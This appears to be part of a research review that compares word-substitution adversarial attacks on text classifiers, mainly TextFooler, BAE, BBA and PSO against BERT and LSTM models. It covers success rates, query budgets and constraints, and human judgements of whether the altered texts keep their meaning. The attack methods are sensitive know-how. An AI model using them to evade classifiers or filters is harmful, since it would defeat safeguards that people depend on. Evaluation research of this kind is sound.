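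It may explain why the ranking of the two attacks reverses. On MR with an LSTM as the target model, Garg and Ramakrishnan's accuracies give BAE-R a success rate of 70.2% and TextFooler 68.6%. In TextAttack, BAE-R's rate is 74.4% and TextFooler's is 97.4%. BAE-R goes from 1.6 points ahead to 23 points behind, mostly because TextFooler does better against the TextAttack model.

A separate experiment in the TextAttack paper gave a similar result. Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM on 3,000 texts from SST-2, another dataset of film-review sentences. TextFooler reduced its accuracy from 77.30% to 2.23%, a success rate of 97.1%, and BAE reduced it to 25.51%, a success rate of 67.0%. The team then trained the LSTM on texts altered by TextFooler. This lowered TextFooler's success rate to 52.1% and BAE's to 36.4%, with after-attack accuracies of 29.63% and 39.36%, but it also lowered clean accuracy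 to 61.85%.

Perturbed-word percentages are also hard to compare, because papers probably divide by different word counts. On the entailment dataset SNLI, Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler changed 18.5% of the words, compared with 7.2% in TextAttack's run. Jin and colleagues count only the second sentence of each pair, which averages eight words, so 18.5% is about one and a half words. The same number of changes would be 7.2% of about 21 words, a plausible length for both sentences together. TextAttack therefore probably divides by the length of the whole pair, although TextFooler changes only the second sentence. Lee and colleagues seem to do the same, since they give an average length of 29.7 words for MultiNLI, where Jin and colleagues give 11.

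BAE's result on SNLI is not directly comparable with TextFooler's. The TextFooler recipe prevents changes to the first sentence, but the BAE recipe lists no such constraint, so BAE can alter either sentence.

### TextFooler-fixed

Lee and colleagues also ran a variant called TextFooler-fixed, which keeps each word's list of acceptable substitutes constant throughout the attack. In TextFooler, the list can change during the attack because whether a candidate passes the similarity check depends on the current text, including any earlier replacements. TextFooler-fixed builds its lists by testing every candidate in the original text. Lee and colleagues needed constant lists so that they could give their own attack the same substitutes.

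The next table gives the success rates of both versions. XLNet is a pretrained language model from 2019 that researchers use for classification much as they use BERT. The last column gives the approximate difference in the number of successfully attacked texts, calculated from the clean accuracies on 500 texts.

| Target model, dataset | TextFooler | TextFooler-fixed | Difference in texts |
|---|---|---|---|
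| BERT, MR | 88.7% | 89.2% | +2 |
| BERT, AG's News | 84.2% | 84.7% | +2 |
| BERT, IMDB | 98.9% | 99.1% | +1 |
| BERT, Yelp | 92.8% | 93.5% | +3 |
| LSTM, MR | 98.2% | 98.2% | 0 |
| LSTM, AG's News | 94.7% | 94.9% | +1 |
| XLNet, MR | 95.2% | 95.0% | −1 |

Between TextFooler-fixed and the original TextFooler, the average number of queries differs by at most six, and the percentage of changed words by at most 0.3 points. A paper that reports 89.2% for TextFooler-fixed and one that reports 88.7% for the original therefore used nearly the same attack, and the choice of variant cannot explain the much larger differences between papers.

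TextFooler-fixed also lets small changes accumulate. Each substitute must pass the similarity check as the only change to the original text, but the attack does not check all the substitutions together. The similar success rates therefore do not show how many altered texts would pass if the attack compared the finished version with the original.

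## Comparisons with the search space and query budget held constant

An attack can raise its success rate by searching better or by accepting more altered texts. If a paper changes both the search method and the constraints, the success rate does not show which change helped. Jin and colleagues' comparison of TextFooler with Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack has this problem. TextFooler succeeded more often, but Morris and colleagues point out that it accepted substitutes with a word similarity as low as 0.5, while the genetic attack required at least 0.75.

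Constraints have a large effect because they determine the size of the search space. If a text has W words and each has T acceptable substitutes, there are (T+1)^W − 1 altered texts, with 1 subtracted for the original. Five words with four substitutes each give 5^5 − 1 = 3,124. A looser constraint that allows eight substitutes per word gives 9^5 − 1 = 59,048, almost 19 times as many, and any of the extra texts might fool the classifier.

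A search like TextFooler's visits each word once, so it tests at most W × T replacements, where W is the number of words that can be replaced and T is the number of candidates for each. With five words and four candidates each, it tests at most 20 of the 3,124 possible altered texts. A better search method might find an adversarial example among the rest under the same constraints.

### Greedy and genetic search under the same constraints

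Morris and colleagues used the TextAttack library to compare TextFooler's greedy search with the genetic search under the same constraints. Both searches attacked BERT on 1,000 sentences from MR. They ran both searches twice, once with TextFooler's constraints and once with those of TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler that they had tuned to human judgements.

| Constraints | Search method | Attack success rate | Perturbed words | Queries |
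|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted | Greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

When both attacks had the same constraints, TextFooler's success rate was 3.9 points below the genetic attack's, which suggests that its earlier lead did not come from its search method. Under the strict constraints the gap was 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. Changing the constraints shifted success rates by more than 80 points with either search method.

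Morris and colleagues conclude that TextFooler's higher published success rate came from looser constraints. The experiment supports this but does not quite prove it, because the separately trained target models in Jin and colleagues' comparison could also have contributed. Running TextFooler's search under the genetic attack's own constraints would be a more direct test.

TextFooler's search needs far fewer queries than the genetic search, which used 42 times as many under TextFooler's constraints and 164 times as many under the strict ones.

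### A benchmark with three search spaces

Three of the same researchers took part in a larger comparison. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, tested these methods:

- **Greedy search** tries every substitute for every word, keeps the best single change and repeats.
- **Beam search** does the same but keeps the best four or eight texts at each step.
- **Ranked greedy search** ranks the words once and replaces them in that order, as TextFooler and BAE do. The rankings included deletion, the PWWS score and a random order.
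- **Genetic search** is the method of Alzantot and colleagues, with the same settings.
- **Particle swarm optimisation (PSO)** also keeps 60 versions for up to 20 rounds. It changes each one at random and mixes it with the best text that version has reached so far and the best that any version has reached.

They ran every method in three search spaces. All three require substitutes to be the same part of speech as the original word.

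| Search space | Source of substitutes | Minimum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Counter-fitted neighbours | 0.9 between words, 0.9 on BERTScore |
| HowNet | A database that describes words by basic units of meaning | 0.9 on BERTScore |
| WordNet | Synonyms in WordNet | 0.9 on USE |

BERTScore estimates how similar two texts are by matching the vectors that BERT computes for their words. Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on Yelp, MR and SNLI, and an LSTM on Yelp and MR. They tested each of these five pairings of model and dataset with three search spaces, for a total of 15 scenarios. They attacked 1,000 texts each from Yelp and SNLI, and 500 from MR.

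The next table gives the success rates for BERT on Yelp, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Search method | Embedding | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy, random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Ranked greedy, deletion | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam, eight texts | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
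| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
| PSO | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

Deletion-ranked search, which is essentially TextFooler's, succeeds on 33.7% of the reviews in the embedding space, 91.9% in the HowNet space and 54.3% in the third space. PSO succeeds on 47.2% in the embedding space, but it uses 107 times as many queries. A paper that compared deletion ranking in the HowNet space with PSO in the embedding space would report 91.9% against 47.2%. Deletion ranking would look much better, although PSO has the higher success rate in all three spaces.

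The table does not show how much of the difference between spaces comes from the source of substitutes. The embedding and HowNet spaces have the same limits on BERTScore and part of speech, but only the embedding space limits word similarity. The WordNet space uses a different measure of sentence similarity.

Thresholds can make a large difference to success rates. On MR with BERT, the deletion-ranked search succeeded on 17.0% of sentences in the embedding space and 91.1% under TextFooler's own constraints, although both set-ups drew substitutes from the same counter-fitted embeddings. The most obvious difference between them is the word-similarity threshold, which was 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

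### When the search method matters more

Yoo and colleagues describe the search method's effect on success as modest, which is true in most of their scenarios but not for BERT on MR in the HowNet space.

| BERT on MR | Embedding | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy, deletion | 17.0% | 53.6% | 54.0% |
| Ranked greedy, PWWS score | 21.0% | 73.6% | 58.2% |
| Greedy | 20.6% | 78.6% | 59.4% |
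| PSO | 21.8% | 82.4% | 65.4% |

In the HowNet space, plain greedy search beats deletion ranking by 25 points. The PWWS score, which also includes the damage done by each word's best substitute, closes most of that gap, so the problem seems to be ranking words by deletion.

Stronger search methods find adversarial examples for many more sentences in the HowNet space than in the WordNet space, although deletion ranking has about the same success rate in both. A success rate therefore reflects only the adversarial examples that the search method finds, which may be fewer than the search space contains.

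In the strict embedding space, the methods differ by less than five points. A better search can gain little if few texts in a space fool the classifier. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) similarly found that an optimisation-based search did not improve on TextAttack's benchmark results under the usual constraints, and improved on them only slightly without those constraints. Simple rules that pick nearest neighbours without consulting the target model had substantial success with about a tenth of the queries. Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark tasks are too easy and the constraints too strict for meaningful research on search methods.

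The benchmark also shows how much word ranking matters when the number of changes isn't fixed, a question the TextFooler paper left open. Yoo and colleagues let the attack continue until it succeeded or ran out of words. Deletion ranking still beat random order in 14 of the 15 scenarios, but the median advantage was only 1.7 points and the largest was 19.6, for BERT on Yelp in the HowNet space.

The order in which the attack tries words has a more consistent effect on how many words it changes. For this comparison, Yoo and colleagues used only texts on which every search method had succeeded. For BERT on Yelp in the embedding space, random order changed 8.2% of the words, deletion ranking 6.9% and beam search 3.2%, so deletion ranking changed about twice as many words as beam search.

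### How queries grow with text length

The maximum number of queries grows at a different rate for each method. In the next table, W is the number of words, T the number of substitutes per word, b the number of texts that beam search keeps, p the number of versions in a genetic or PSO search, and g the number of rounds.

| Search method | Queries grow in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Ranked greedy | W × T |
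| Greedy | W² × T |
| Beam | b × W² × T |
| Genetic | g × p × T |
| PSO | g × p × W × T |

The maximum number of queries for plain greedy search grows with the square of the text's length, because the search reconsiders every word before each change. Searches usually stop long before the maximum, but the average number of queries still rises faster with length for greedy search than for deletion ranking. In Jin and colleagues' samples, Yelp reviews were 7.6 times as long as MR sentences. For attacks on BERT in the embedding space, going from MR to Yelp multiplied the average number of queries by 6.5 for deletion ranking (29 to 189), by 23 for greedy search (35 to 810) and by 32 for beam search with eight texts (175 to 5,546).

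On very short texts, ranking the words can use more queries than it saves. For BERT on SNLI in the embedding space, greedy search succeeded on 19.8% of texts with 7 queries, while deletion ranking succeeded on 18.5% with 22. So few substitutes passed the constraints that testing them all took fewer queries than deleting each word in turn.

### Success at a fixed budget

Yoo and colleagues plotted success rates against the maximum number of queries per text, because an average number of queries does not show how often an attack would succeed under a fixed limit. The maximum went up to 20,000 on Yelp and 3,000 on MR and SNLI.

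On Yelp and MR, the ranked greedy searches do best at small budgets. Greedy and beam search overtake them as the budget grows, and the genetic search and PSO do worse. SNLI is an exception because ranking does not help enough there to justify the queries it uses.

At the smallest query budgets, attacking words in random order succeeds more often than ranking them by deletion first. With a limit of 150 queries, neither TextFooler nor BAE could finish ranking the words of a 152-word review, so their success rate on reviews of that length would be zero.

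Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of one or two sentences, and ranked greedy search for longer texts or when time is short. Particle swarm optimization (PSO) needed 6.3 times as many queries on average, excluding one outlier, as beam search with a beam width of eight, but its success rate was only 1.2% higher.

### Separating candidates from constraints in TextFooler and BAE

Since TextFooler and BAE-R use nearly the same search, a difference in their success rates on the same texts and target model comes from their candidates and constraints. In the TextAttack paper, TextFooler succeeds against BERT on 88.7% of MR sentences, while BAE-R succeeds on 61.5%. The 27-point gap could arise because TextFooler's counter-fitted neighbours are more damaging than the words BERT suggests for BAE-R, because TextFooler's constraints are looser, or both.

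An experiment could separate the two causes by combining each source of candidates with each set of constraints:

| | TextFooler's constraints | BAE's constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted neighbours | TextFooler | New combination |
| BERT's suggestions | New combination | BAE-R |

The search method, target model, texts and number of candidates per word would stay the same. Comparing rows within a column would then show the effect of the candidates, and comparing columns within a row would show the effect of the constraints. If counter-fitted neighbours succeeded on 65% of sentences under BAE's constraints (an invented figure), changing TextFooler's constraints first would account for 23.7 points of the gap between TextFooler and BAE-R, and then changing the candidates would account for 3.5.

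The other new combination might give a different split, because the effect of TextFooler's minimum word similarity depends on where the candidates come from. It removes few of the nearest neighbours but would probably remove most of BERT's suggestions. The experiment would also need a second search method, because deletion ranking can make two unequal search spaces look alike, as it did with HowNet and WordNet.

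Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that BAE-R does worse against BERT because its candidates come from the same model. A third row, with candidates from a different language model, would test this explanation.

### One search method in both spaces

Lee and colleagues provide part of this evidence. They ran the same new search method in TextFooler's space and in BAE's, although the candidates and constraints still change together. Their Blockwise Bayesian Attack (BBA) works as follows:

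1. It divides the text into blocks of 40 words and starts with the block whose deletion affects the classifier most.
2. It queries the classifier with random combinations of substitutes in that block.
3. It fits a statistical model that predicts the effect of untested combinations and estimates how much each word position matters.
4. It uses the predictions to choose four promising and varied texts, each one word different from the best text so far, queries them and updates the model.
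5. Once the label flips, it spends further queries looking for a version with fewer changes.

Unlike TextFooler, BBA can revise a substitution it has already made. The next table shows attacks on BERT, using 500 texts per dataset, with the average number of queries in brackets. TextFooler-fixed is the greedy search in TextFooler's search space.

| Dataset | TextFooler's space, greedy | TextFooler's space, BBA | BAE's space, greedy | BAE's space, BBA |
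|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 89.2% (115) | 95.7% (67) | 81.3% (87) | 93.1% (57) |
| AG's News | 84.7% (346) | 96.0% (154) | 53.7% (329) | 73.6% (246) |
| Yelp | 93.5% (461) | 99.8% (319) | 88.1% (402) | 97.8% (266) |
| IMDB | 99.1% (712) | 99.6% (339) | 95.2% (592) | 98.9% (353) |

BBA succeeds more often than greedy search in both search spaces and uses fewer queries. With either method, TextFooler's space gives a higher success rate than BAE's on every dataset. The gap is smaller with BBA, partly because rates close to 100% leave little room for a difference. On AG's News, the gap with BBA is still 22.4 points, so a weak search cannot be the main reason for BAE's poor result there.

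On MR and Yelp, changing the search method for only one of the attacks would reverse their ranking. BBA in BAE's search space succeeds on 93.1% of MR sentences, compared with 89.2% for greedy search in TextFooler's space. If BAE had used BBA's search, readers might have credited the language model for its higher success rate on MR. These results depend on how Lee and colleagues set up BAE, which they do not describe.

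The figures also matter when testing a defence with TextFooler, because most of the accuracy that survives the attack is due to the limits of its search. On AG's News, the classifier's accuracy falls from 93.8% to 14.4% under greedy search and to 3.8% under BBA. In one example from MR, TextFooler failed on a negative review containing "suffers from a decided lack of creative storytelling". BBA flipped the label by replacing "suffers" with "undergo" and "lack" with "dearth".

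Lee and colleagues also compared BBA with PSO in the HowNet space. On MR, the two methods had identical success rates against each of three target models, including 90.9% against BERT. Because the methods are so different, both probably found nearly every text that can be attacked successfully in that space. If so, these rates reflect the limits of the space rather than the quality of either method. BBA used 403 queries and PSO used 6,299.

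### Fewer queries in TextFooler's space

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, kept the greedy replacement step but changed how words are ranked. Their attack ranks each word by the product of two scores. The first is the weight the word receives from an attention model, a separate classifier that they trained on a different dataset. To compute the second, the attack replaces the word with each possible substitute, groups the resulting texts by their USE vectors and queries the target model with one text from each group. The second score is the largest fall in the probability of the correct label among these queries.

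They compared this attack with each earlier one in the earlier attack's own search space. These are the results in TextFooler's space:

| Target model, dataset | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, new attack | Queries, TextFooler | Queries, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 98.8% | 98.4% | 1,130 | 750 |
| BERT, Yelp | 94.6% | 93.2% | 810 | 546 |
| BERT, MultiNLI | 85.9% | 86.2% | 113 | 100 |
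| LSTM, IMDB | 100% | 100% | 544 | 330 |
| LSTM, Yelp | 100% | 100% | 449 | 324 |
| LSTM, MultiNLI | 95.9% | 96.2% | 105 | 88 |

The success rates are almost the same, and the new attack uses 27% fewer queries on average than TextFooler. The paper's headline saving of 75% also includes comparisons with PWWS, PSO and the genetic attack, which use far more queries than TextFooler on long texts. Unlike TextFooler, the new attack also needs labelled texts from a similar task to train its attention model.

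The attack of Maheshwary and colleagues used more queries than TextFooler-fixed when Lee and colleagues ran both against BERT, averaging 770 on IMDB and 550 on Yelp compared with 712 and 461, though it changed fewer words. The two papers' results differ mainly in TextFooler's query count, which was 1,130 on IMDB in the earlier paper. Much of the reduction in queries originally reported may therefore have come from a TextFooler implementation that used more queries than necessary.

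Maheshwary and colleagues also tested fixed budgets of up to 2,500 queries on 500 texts, using PWWS's search space. With 1,000 queries per text, their attack succeeded on at least 200 more IMDB reviews than the best earlier attack. Without a limit, PWWS had a slightly higher success rate against BERT, 97.5% compared with 96.4%. PWWS averaged 1,584 queries, so a limit of 1,000 stops many attacks that would have succeeded.

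### Matched budgets in 2025 and 2026

*LBA* reports the effect of a budget on TextFooler itself. *LBA* (2026) compares attacks at three query budgets, which it calls tiny, tight and moderate. Four sets of results for TextFooler are:

| Tiny budget | Tight budget | Moderate budget |
|---|---|---|
| 26.2% | 74.7% | 96.1% |
| 22.5% | 69.2% | 89.2% |
| 37.1% | 82.5% | 95.7% |
| 77.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

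In the first row, changing only the budget shifts the success rate by 70 points. The budget can also affect the apparent quality of the texts. In the second row, the share of changed words rises from 6.9% at the tiny budget to 14.5% at the moderate one, probably because the attack breaks only the easier texts at a tiny budget.

*LBA* is a hard-label attack, so it uses only the predicted label, while TextFooler as published needs the predicted probabilities. If *LBA*'s comparison gave TextFooler those probabilities, both attacks had the same number of queries, but TextFooler got more information from each one.

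Other recent papers give every attack the same query budget but compare only hard-label attacks. *PivotAttack* (2026) includes seven earlier attacks and varies the budget, and *OASIS* (2026) includes nine. *OASIS* uses the same tool to constrain attacks and to measure the similarity of the altered texts, so its similarity scores have the same weakness as USE similarity scores in older papers.

In the soft-label setting, *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) separates choosing a word from changing it. It combines a selection method that uses fewer queries with a more effective one, to save queries in the first step only. If the second step stays the same, any difference in success or queries comes from the selection.

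### The case for comparing complete attacks

Garg and Ramakrishnan's comparison of BAE with TextFooler is more useful to attackers and defenders than one in a shared search space, because attackers use a complete attack, including its constraints, and a defence has to withstand all of it. BAE's main contribution is its source of candidates, so a test that gave it TextFooler's substitutes would remove what was new about it.

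The right constraints also depend on the attack's purpose. Morris and colleagues, who argue for separating search methods from constraints, accept that fewer or looser constraints are appropriate in some situations. Their example is people who download an illegally distributed PDF. These readers know that someone has altered the document and do not mind as long as the meaning is intact, so an attack would gain no advantage by avoiding suspicion.

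This argument works only if the texts from both attacks are good enough for the same purpose. Otherwise, the attack with the lower standard has an advantage unrelated to the classifier's weaknesses. Moving the deletion-ranked search from the embedding space to HowNet raised its success rate on Yelp by 58 points, but HowNet's substitutes can be poor. In one IMDB review that Lee and colleagues reproduce, PSO changed "my impression" to "my career" and "members of the squad" to "members of the world". A fair comparison of complete attacks therefore needs a measure of text quality independent of both attacks' constraints, such as human judgement.

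## Do the altered texts keep their meaning? Human studies and corrected success rates

A success rate counts every flipped label as a mistake by the classifier, but a flip is only a mistake if the correct label stays the same after the attack. In one MR film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's prediction went from positive to negative. The attack counts as a success even though many readers would also change their label to negative.

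Suppose an attack changes a classifier's predictions on 80 of 100 correctly classified reviews, but its edits also change the correct label for 20 of those 80. The classifier then made 60 mistakes, not 80. All 80 texts met the attack's own constraints, so human readers are needed to find the 20.

An altered text can keep its correct label even when its meaning changes. Chiang and Lee reproduce a news item in which TextFooler changed "arthritis patients in Singapore" to "bursitis patients in Malaysia". The new version reports something false, but its topic label is still correct. The opposite can also happen. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that distinguishes Modern English from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but could change its correct label. Some human studies asked about labels and others about meaning, and TextFooler does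 much better in those that asked about labels.

### What readers thought of TextFooler's texts

Morris and colleagues took 100 successful TextFooler attacks on BERT from each of IMDB, Yelp and MR. For each attack, ten workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

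The average rating was 3.41 on IMDB, 3.37 on MR and 3.05 on Yelp. A rating of 3 means "not sure", and Morris and colleagues propose a minimum average of 4 ("agree") for saying that a text has kept its meaning. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues averaged lower, at 2.70. The workers often disagreed, and on a typical pair of texts only about half of them chose the most common answer.

LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 61.2% of TextFooler's successes on Yelp, 52.8% on IMDB and 28.3% on MR. The share rises with the average number of words the attack changes per text, which is about 21 on Yelp, 13 on IMDB and 3 on MR. Many of the errors are ones people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick" for "a grating, emaciated flick".

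Workers also read a shuffled mix of original MR sentences and sentences altered by TextFooler, and guessed which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They judged 57.0% of the altered sentences and 18.6% of the originals to be altered.

### TFAdjusted: the same search with stricter constraints

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but tightens its constraints until readers agree, on average, that the meaning is the same. It differs from TextFooler in three ways:

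- The minimum similarity between a word and its substitute is 0.9 instead of 0.5. The team chose this value after workers rated pairs of words.
- The minimum similarity between sentences is 0.98, measured with a version of BERT trained to compare sentences. The team tried five thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had workers rate 100 texts at each.
- LanguageTool must not find any new errors.

The 0.98 threshold applies to a different sentence encoder, so it is not comparable with TextFooler's USE threshold, although Chiang and Lee list it as a USE threshold.

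The average meaning rating rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on MR, and workers' accuracy in spotting altered MR sentences fell to 58.8%. However, the success rate dropped sharply. The next table shows this drop and the results of removing one constraint at a time.

| Dataset, with BERT as target model | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | Without word similarity | Without sentence similarity | Without grammar checker |
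|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

The word similarity constraint matters most on every dataset. Without it, the attack succeeds on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, so the sentence similarity threshold of 0.98 blocks few attacks there by itself. The grammar checker blocks very few attacks that the other two constraints would allow.

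Morris and colleagues present the first column as the result of running TextFooler, but its rates for IMDB, Yelp and MR match those implied by the accuracies that Jin and colleagues published, so these three are probably the original results. The rates for SNLI and MultiNLI differ from those implied by the published accuracies, which are 95.5% and 88.7%. If the MR rate is an original result, the 76-point drop on MR compares attacks on two different trained copies of BERT. This hardly affects the conclusion, because TextFooler's success rate on MR in Morris and colleagues' own run was 91.1%, which makes the drop even larger.

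TFAdjusted's texts contain more grammatical errors than its scores suggest. It cannot introduce an error that LanguageTool detects, but LanguageTool misses many. When Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to the wrong form, it detected an average of only 0.97 errors per item. They also found that TFAdjusted often just changes a word's ending, since two forms of the same word are very similar by any of these measures.

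Some of these small changes do expose real mistakes. BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when "film" became "films", even though the new sentence is still clearly negative.

Morris and colleagues also used TextFooler and TFAdjusted to create extra training data from MR, which produced 7,382 and 825 altered texts respectively. Adding TextFooler's texts slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews, while adding TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. The difference could come from wrong labels among TextFooler's texts or from their much larger number. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust in five training runs, whereas Jin and colleagues had reported an improvement. Results varied a lot between runs, and Morris and colleagues suspect that the earlier improvement came from a single lucky run.

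### Limits of word vectors and USE

Chiang and Lee tested whether similarity scores can separate good substitutes from bad ones. They used WordNet to collect different kinds of substitutes for words that TextFooler had replaced in AG's News. They measured how well the cosine similarity of counter-fitted embeddings separates synonyms that match the word's sense in the text from each of the other kinds. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than chance.

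| Kind of bad substitute | Separation from right-sense synonyms |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in the wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

A threshold on word similarity therefore filters out antonyms and unrelated words well, but synonyms in the wrong sense poorly. The last figure is below 0.5 because other forms of a word tend to score higher than its true synonyms. This explains why a strict threshold leaves TFAdjusted with so many changed word endings.

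USE has a different weakness, which is that it can score texts as similar even when the replaced words change the meaning. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words per news item, using one kind of substitute at a time, and computed the similarity in 15-word windows, as both attacks do. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did, and even random common words left it at roughly 0.80 or higher. Other sentence encoders behaved similarly, and comparing whole texts gave even higher scores. This is a serious problem for BAE, which relies on USE to reject antonyms and unrelated words.

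USE scores are still informative. Hauser and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept a substitution when its USE score was higher. The check can also be effective if the attack always compares the new text with the original, instead of with the current text as TextAttack's version of TextFooler does. Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler with no USE check, with TextAttack's check and with a check against the original, using a cosine threshold of about 0.88 for both checks:

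| USE check | Success rate, AG's News | Success rate, Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| Compares with the current text | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Compares with the original text | 25.0% | 49.2% |

TextAttack's check barely reduces the success rate, but applying the same threshold to similarity with the original text lowers it by 60 percentage points on AG's News. Most of TextFooler's successes on that dataset therefore depended on drifting further from the original than its threshold seems to allow. USE is too imprecise to show that all of those texts had changed in meaning.

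### Four attacks on the same classifiers

Hauser and colleagues used TextAttack to run TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE against the same two BERT classifiers, one for AG's News and one for Yelp reviews of at most 80 words. They attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset.

They then asked Mechanical Turk workers whether individual substitutions preserve the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral. For each attack, ten workers rated 100 pairs of words without context, and five workers rated 100 substitutions shown in an 11-word extract.

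| Attack | Success rate, AG's News | Success rate, Yelp | Rating, words alone | Rating, in context | Share rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 90.5% | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 92.2% | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 93.5% | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 31.5% | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

All the averages are on the "disagree" side. The PWWS average drops the most when readers see the context, probably because PWWS doesn't account for which sense of a word the text uses. Chiang and Lee found that 20.2% of its replacements in AG's News were synonyms for the word in the right sense, while 75.4% were synonyms for it in some other sense.

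BAE's rating rises only from 1.64 to 1.85 when readers see the context, even though BERT chooses the new words to fit the sentence.

Hauser and colleagues also applied TextFooler's minimum word similarity of 0.5 to the other three attacks. BAE's success rate fell to 0.3% on AG's News and 0.4% on Yelp. Almost all of its successes had used at least one word that TextFooler would have rejected as too different. This test is close to one of the combinations missing from the comparison of candidates and constraints, BERT's suggestions under TextFooler's word constraint, but BAE kept its own sentence threshold.

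They also found that in AG's News, the words TextFooler replaced had a median of 736 occurrences in the training data, while the replacements had a median of 18. For BAE, the medians were 617 and 4. Odd substitutes may work so well partly because they are so rare in the training data.

### How many successes keep every word's meaning?

An altered text usually contains several substitutions, so Hauser and colleagues had to estimate the validity of whole texts from ratings of single substitutions. They call an altered text valid if every substitution in it would receive an average rating above some threshold, and they consider thresholds of 5 to 6 sensible. If a share q of substitutions passes and each passes independently, a text with i substitutions is valid with probability q^i. They average this probability over the numbers of substitutions that each attack makes.

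For TextFooler, q = 0.24, so a text with one substitution has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to 5.8% with two substitutions and 1.4% with three. At the threshold of 5, about 4% of TextFooler's successes are estimated to be valid, compared with slightly fewer for PWWS, less than 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

Hauser and colleagues think these estimates are too generous, because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes even if each one is acceptable. But the estimates could also be too low, because they assume that each substitution is acceptable independently of the others, when some texts may be full of words with good synonyms and others may have none. At the extreme, if acceptable substitutions always occurred together, 24% of TextFooler's successes would be valid regardless of how many words it changed. The 4% is therefore a rough figure.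 It also depends on a strict rule, under which one poor synonym makes the whole text invalid even if the label is obviously unchanged.

### Which label would readers give?

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) used TextAttack to run nine word-level attacks on IMDB, MR and Yelp classifiers based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They recruited 378 adults, about half through a paid survey platform, to read texts of up to 50 words. In the first part, each participant saw five altered texts mixed with five originals, labelled each text's sentiment and guessed whether a computer had altered it. Later, participants saw altered texts next to their originals.

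| Measure | Original texts | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers gave the correct label | 88.8% | 85.9% | 55.4% |
| Readers suspected a computer had altered the text | 21.4% | 61.5% | 50.6% |
| Clarity of meaning, 1 to 4 | 3.44 | 2.72 | 2.64 |
| Meaning preserved, 1 to 4 | | 2.47 | 1.70 |
| Readers said the attack added grammar errors | | 50.5% | 29.0% |

With two labels, guessing would be right half the time, and readers of BAE's texts did little better. TextFooler's result does not differ significantly from that for the original texts. Each attack's texts received about 210 labels (378 × 5 / 9), which gives a margin of error of roughly 5 points for TextFooler and 7 for BAE. The 30-point gap between them is far too large to be chance.

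Readers suspected fewer of BAE's texts than TextFooler's of being altered and noticed fewer new grammar errors in them, as one would expect when a language model chooses the words. But BAE often reversed the sentiment or left it unclear, as in the invented example of "a funny and touching film" becoming "a funny and boring film".

These results contradict the human evaluation in the BAE paper, where annotators labelled 84.6% of BAE-R's altered MR sentences correctly, slightly more than for TextFooler. A likely cause is that TextAttack's recipe omits the antonym filter, since all three of Dyrmishi and colleagues' datasets concern sentiment, where an antonym can reverse the correct label. Their 55.4% therefore applies to the recipe, and the original attack might do considerably better. Hauser and colleagues also used the recipe, so the same caution applies to their low ratings.

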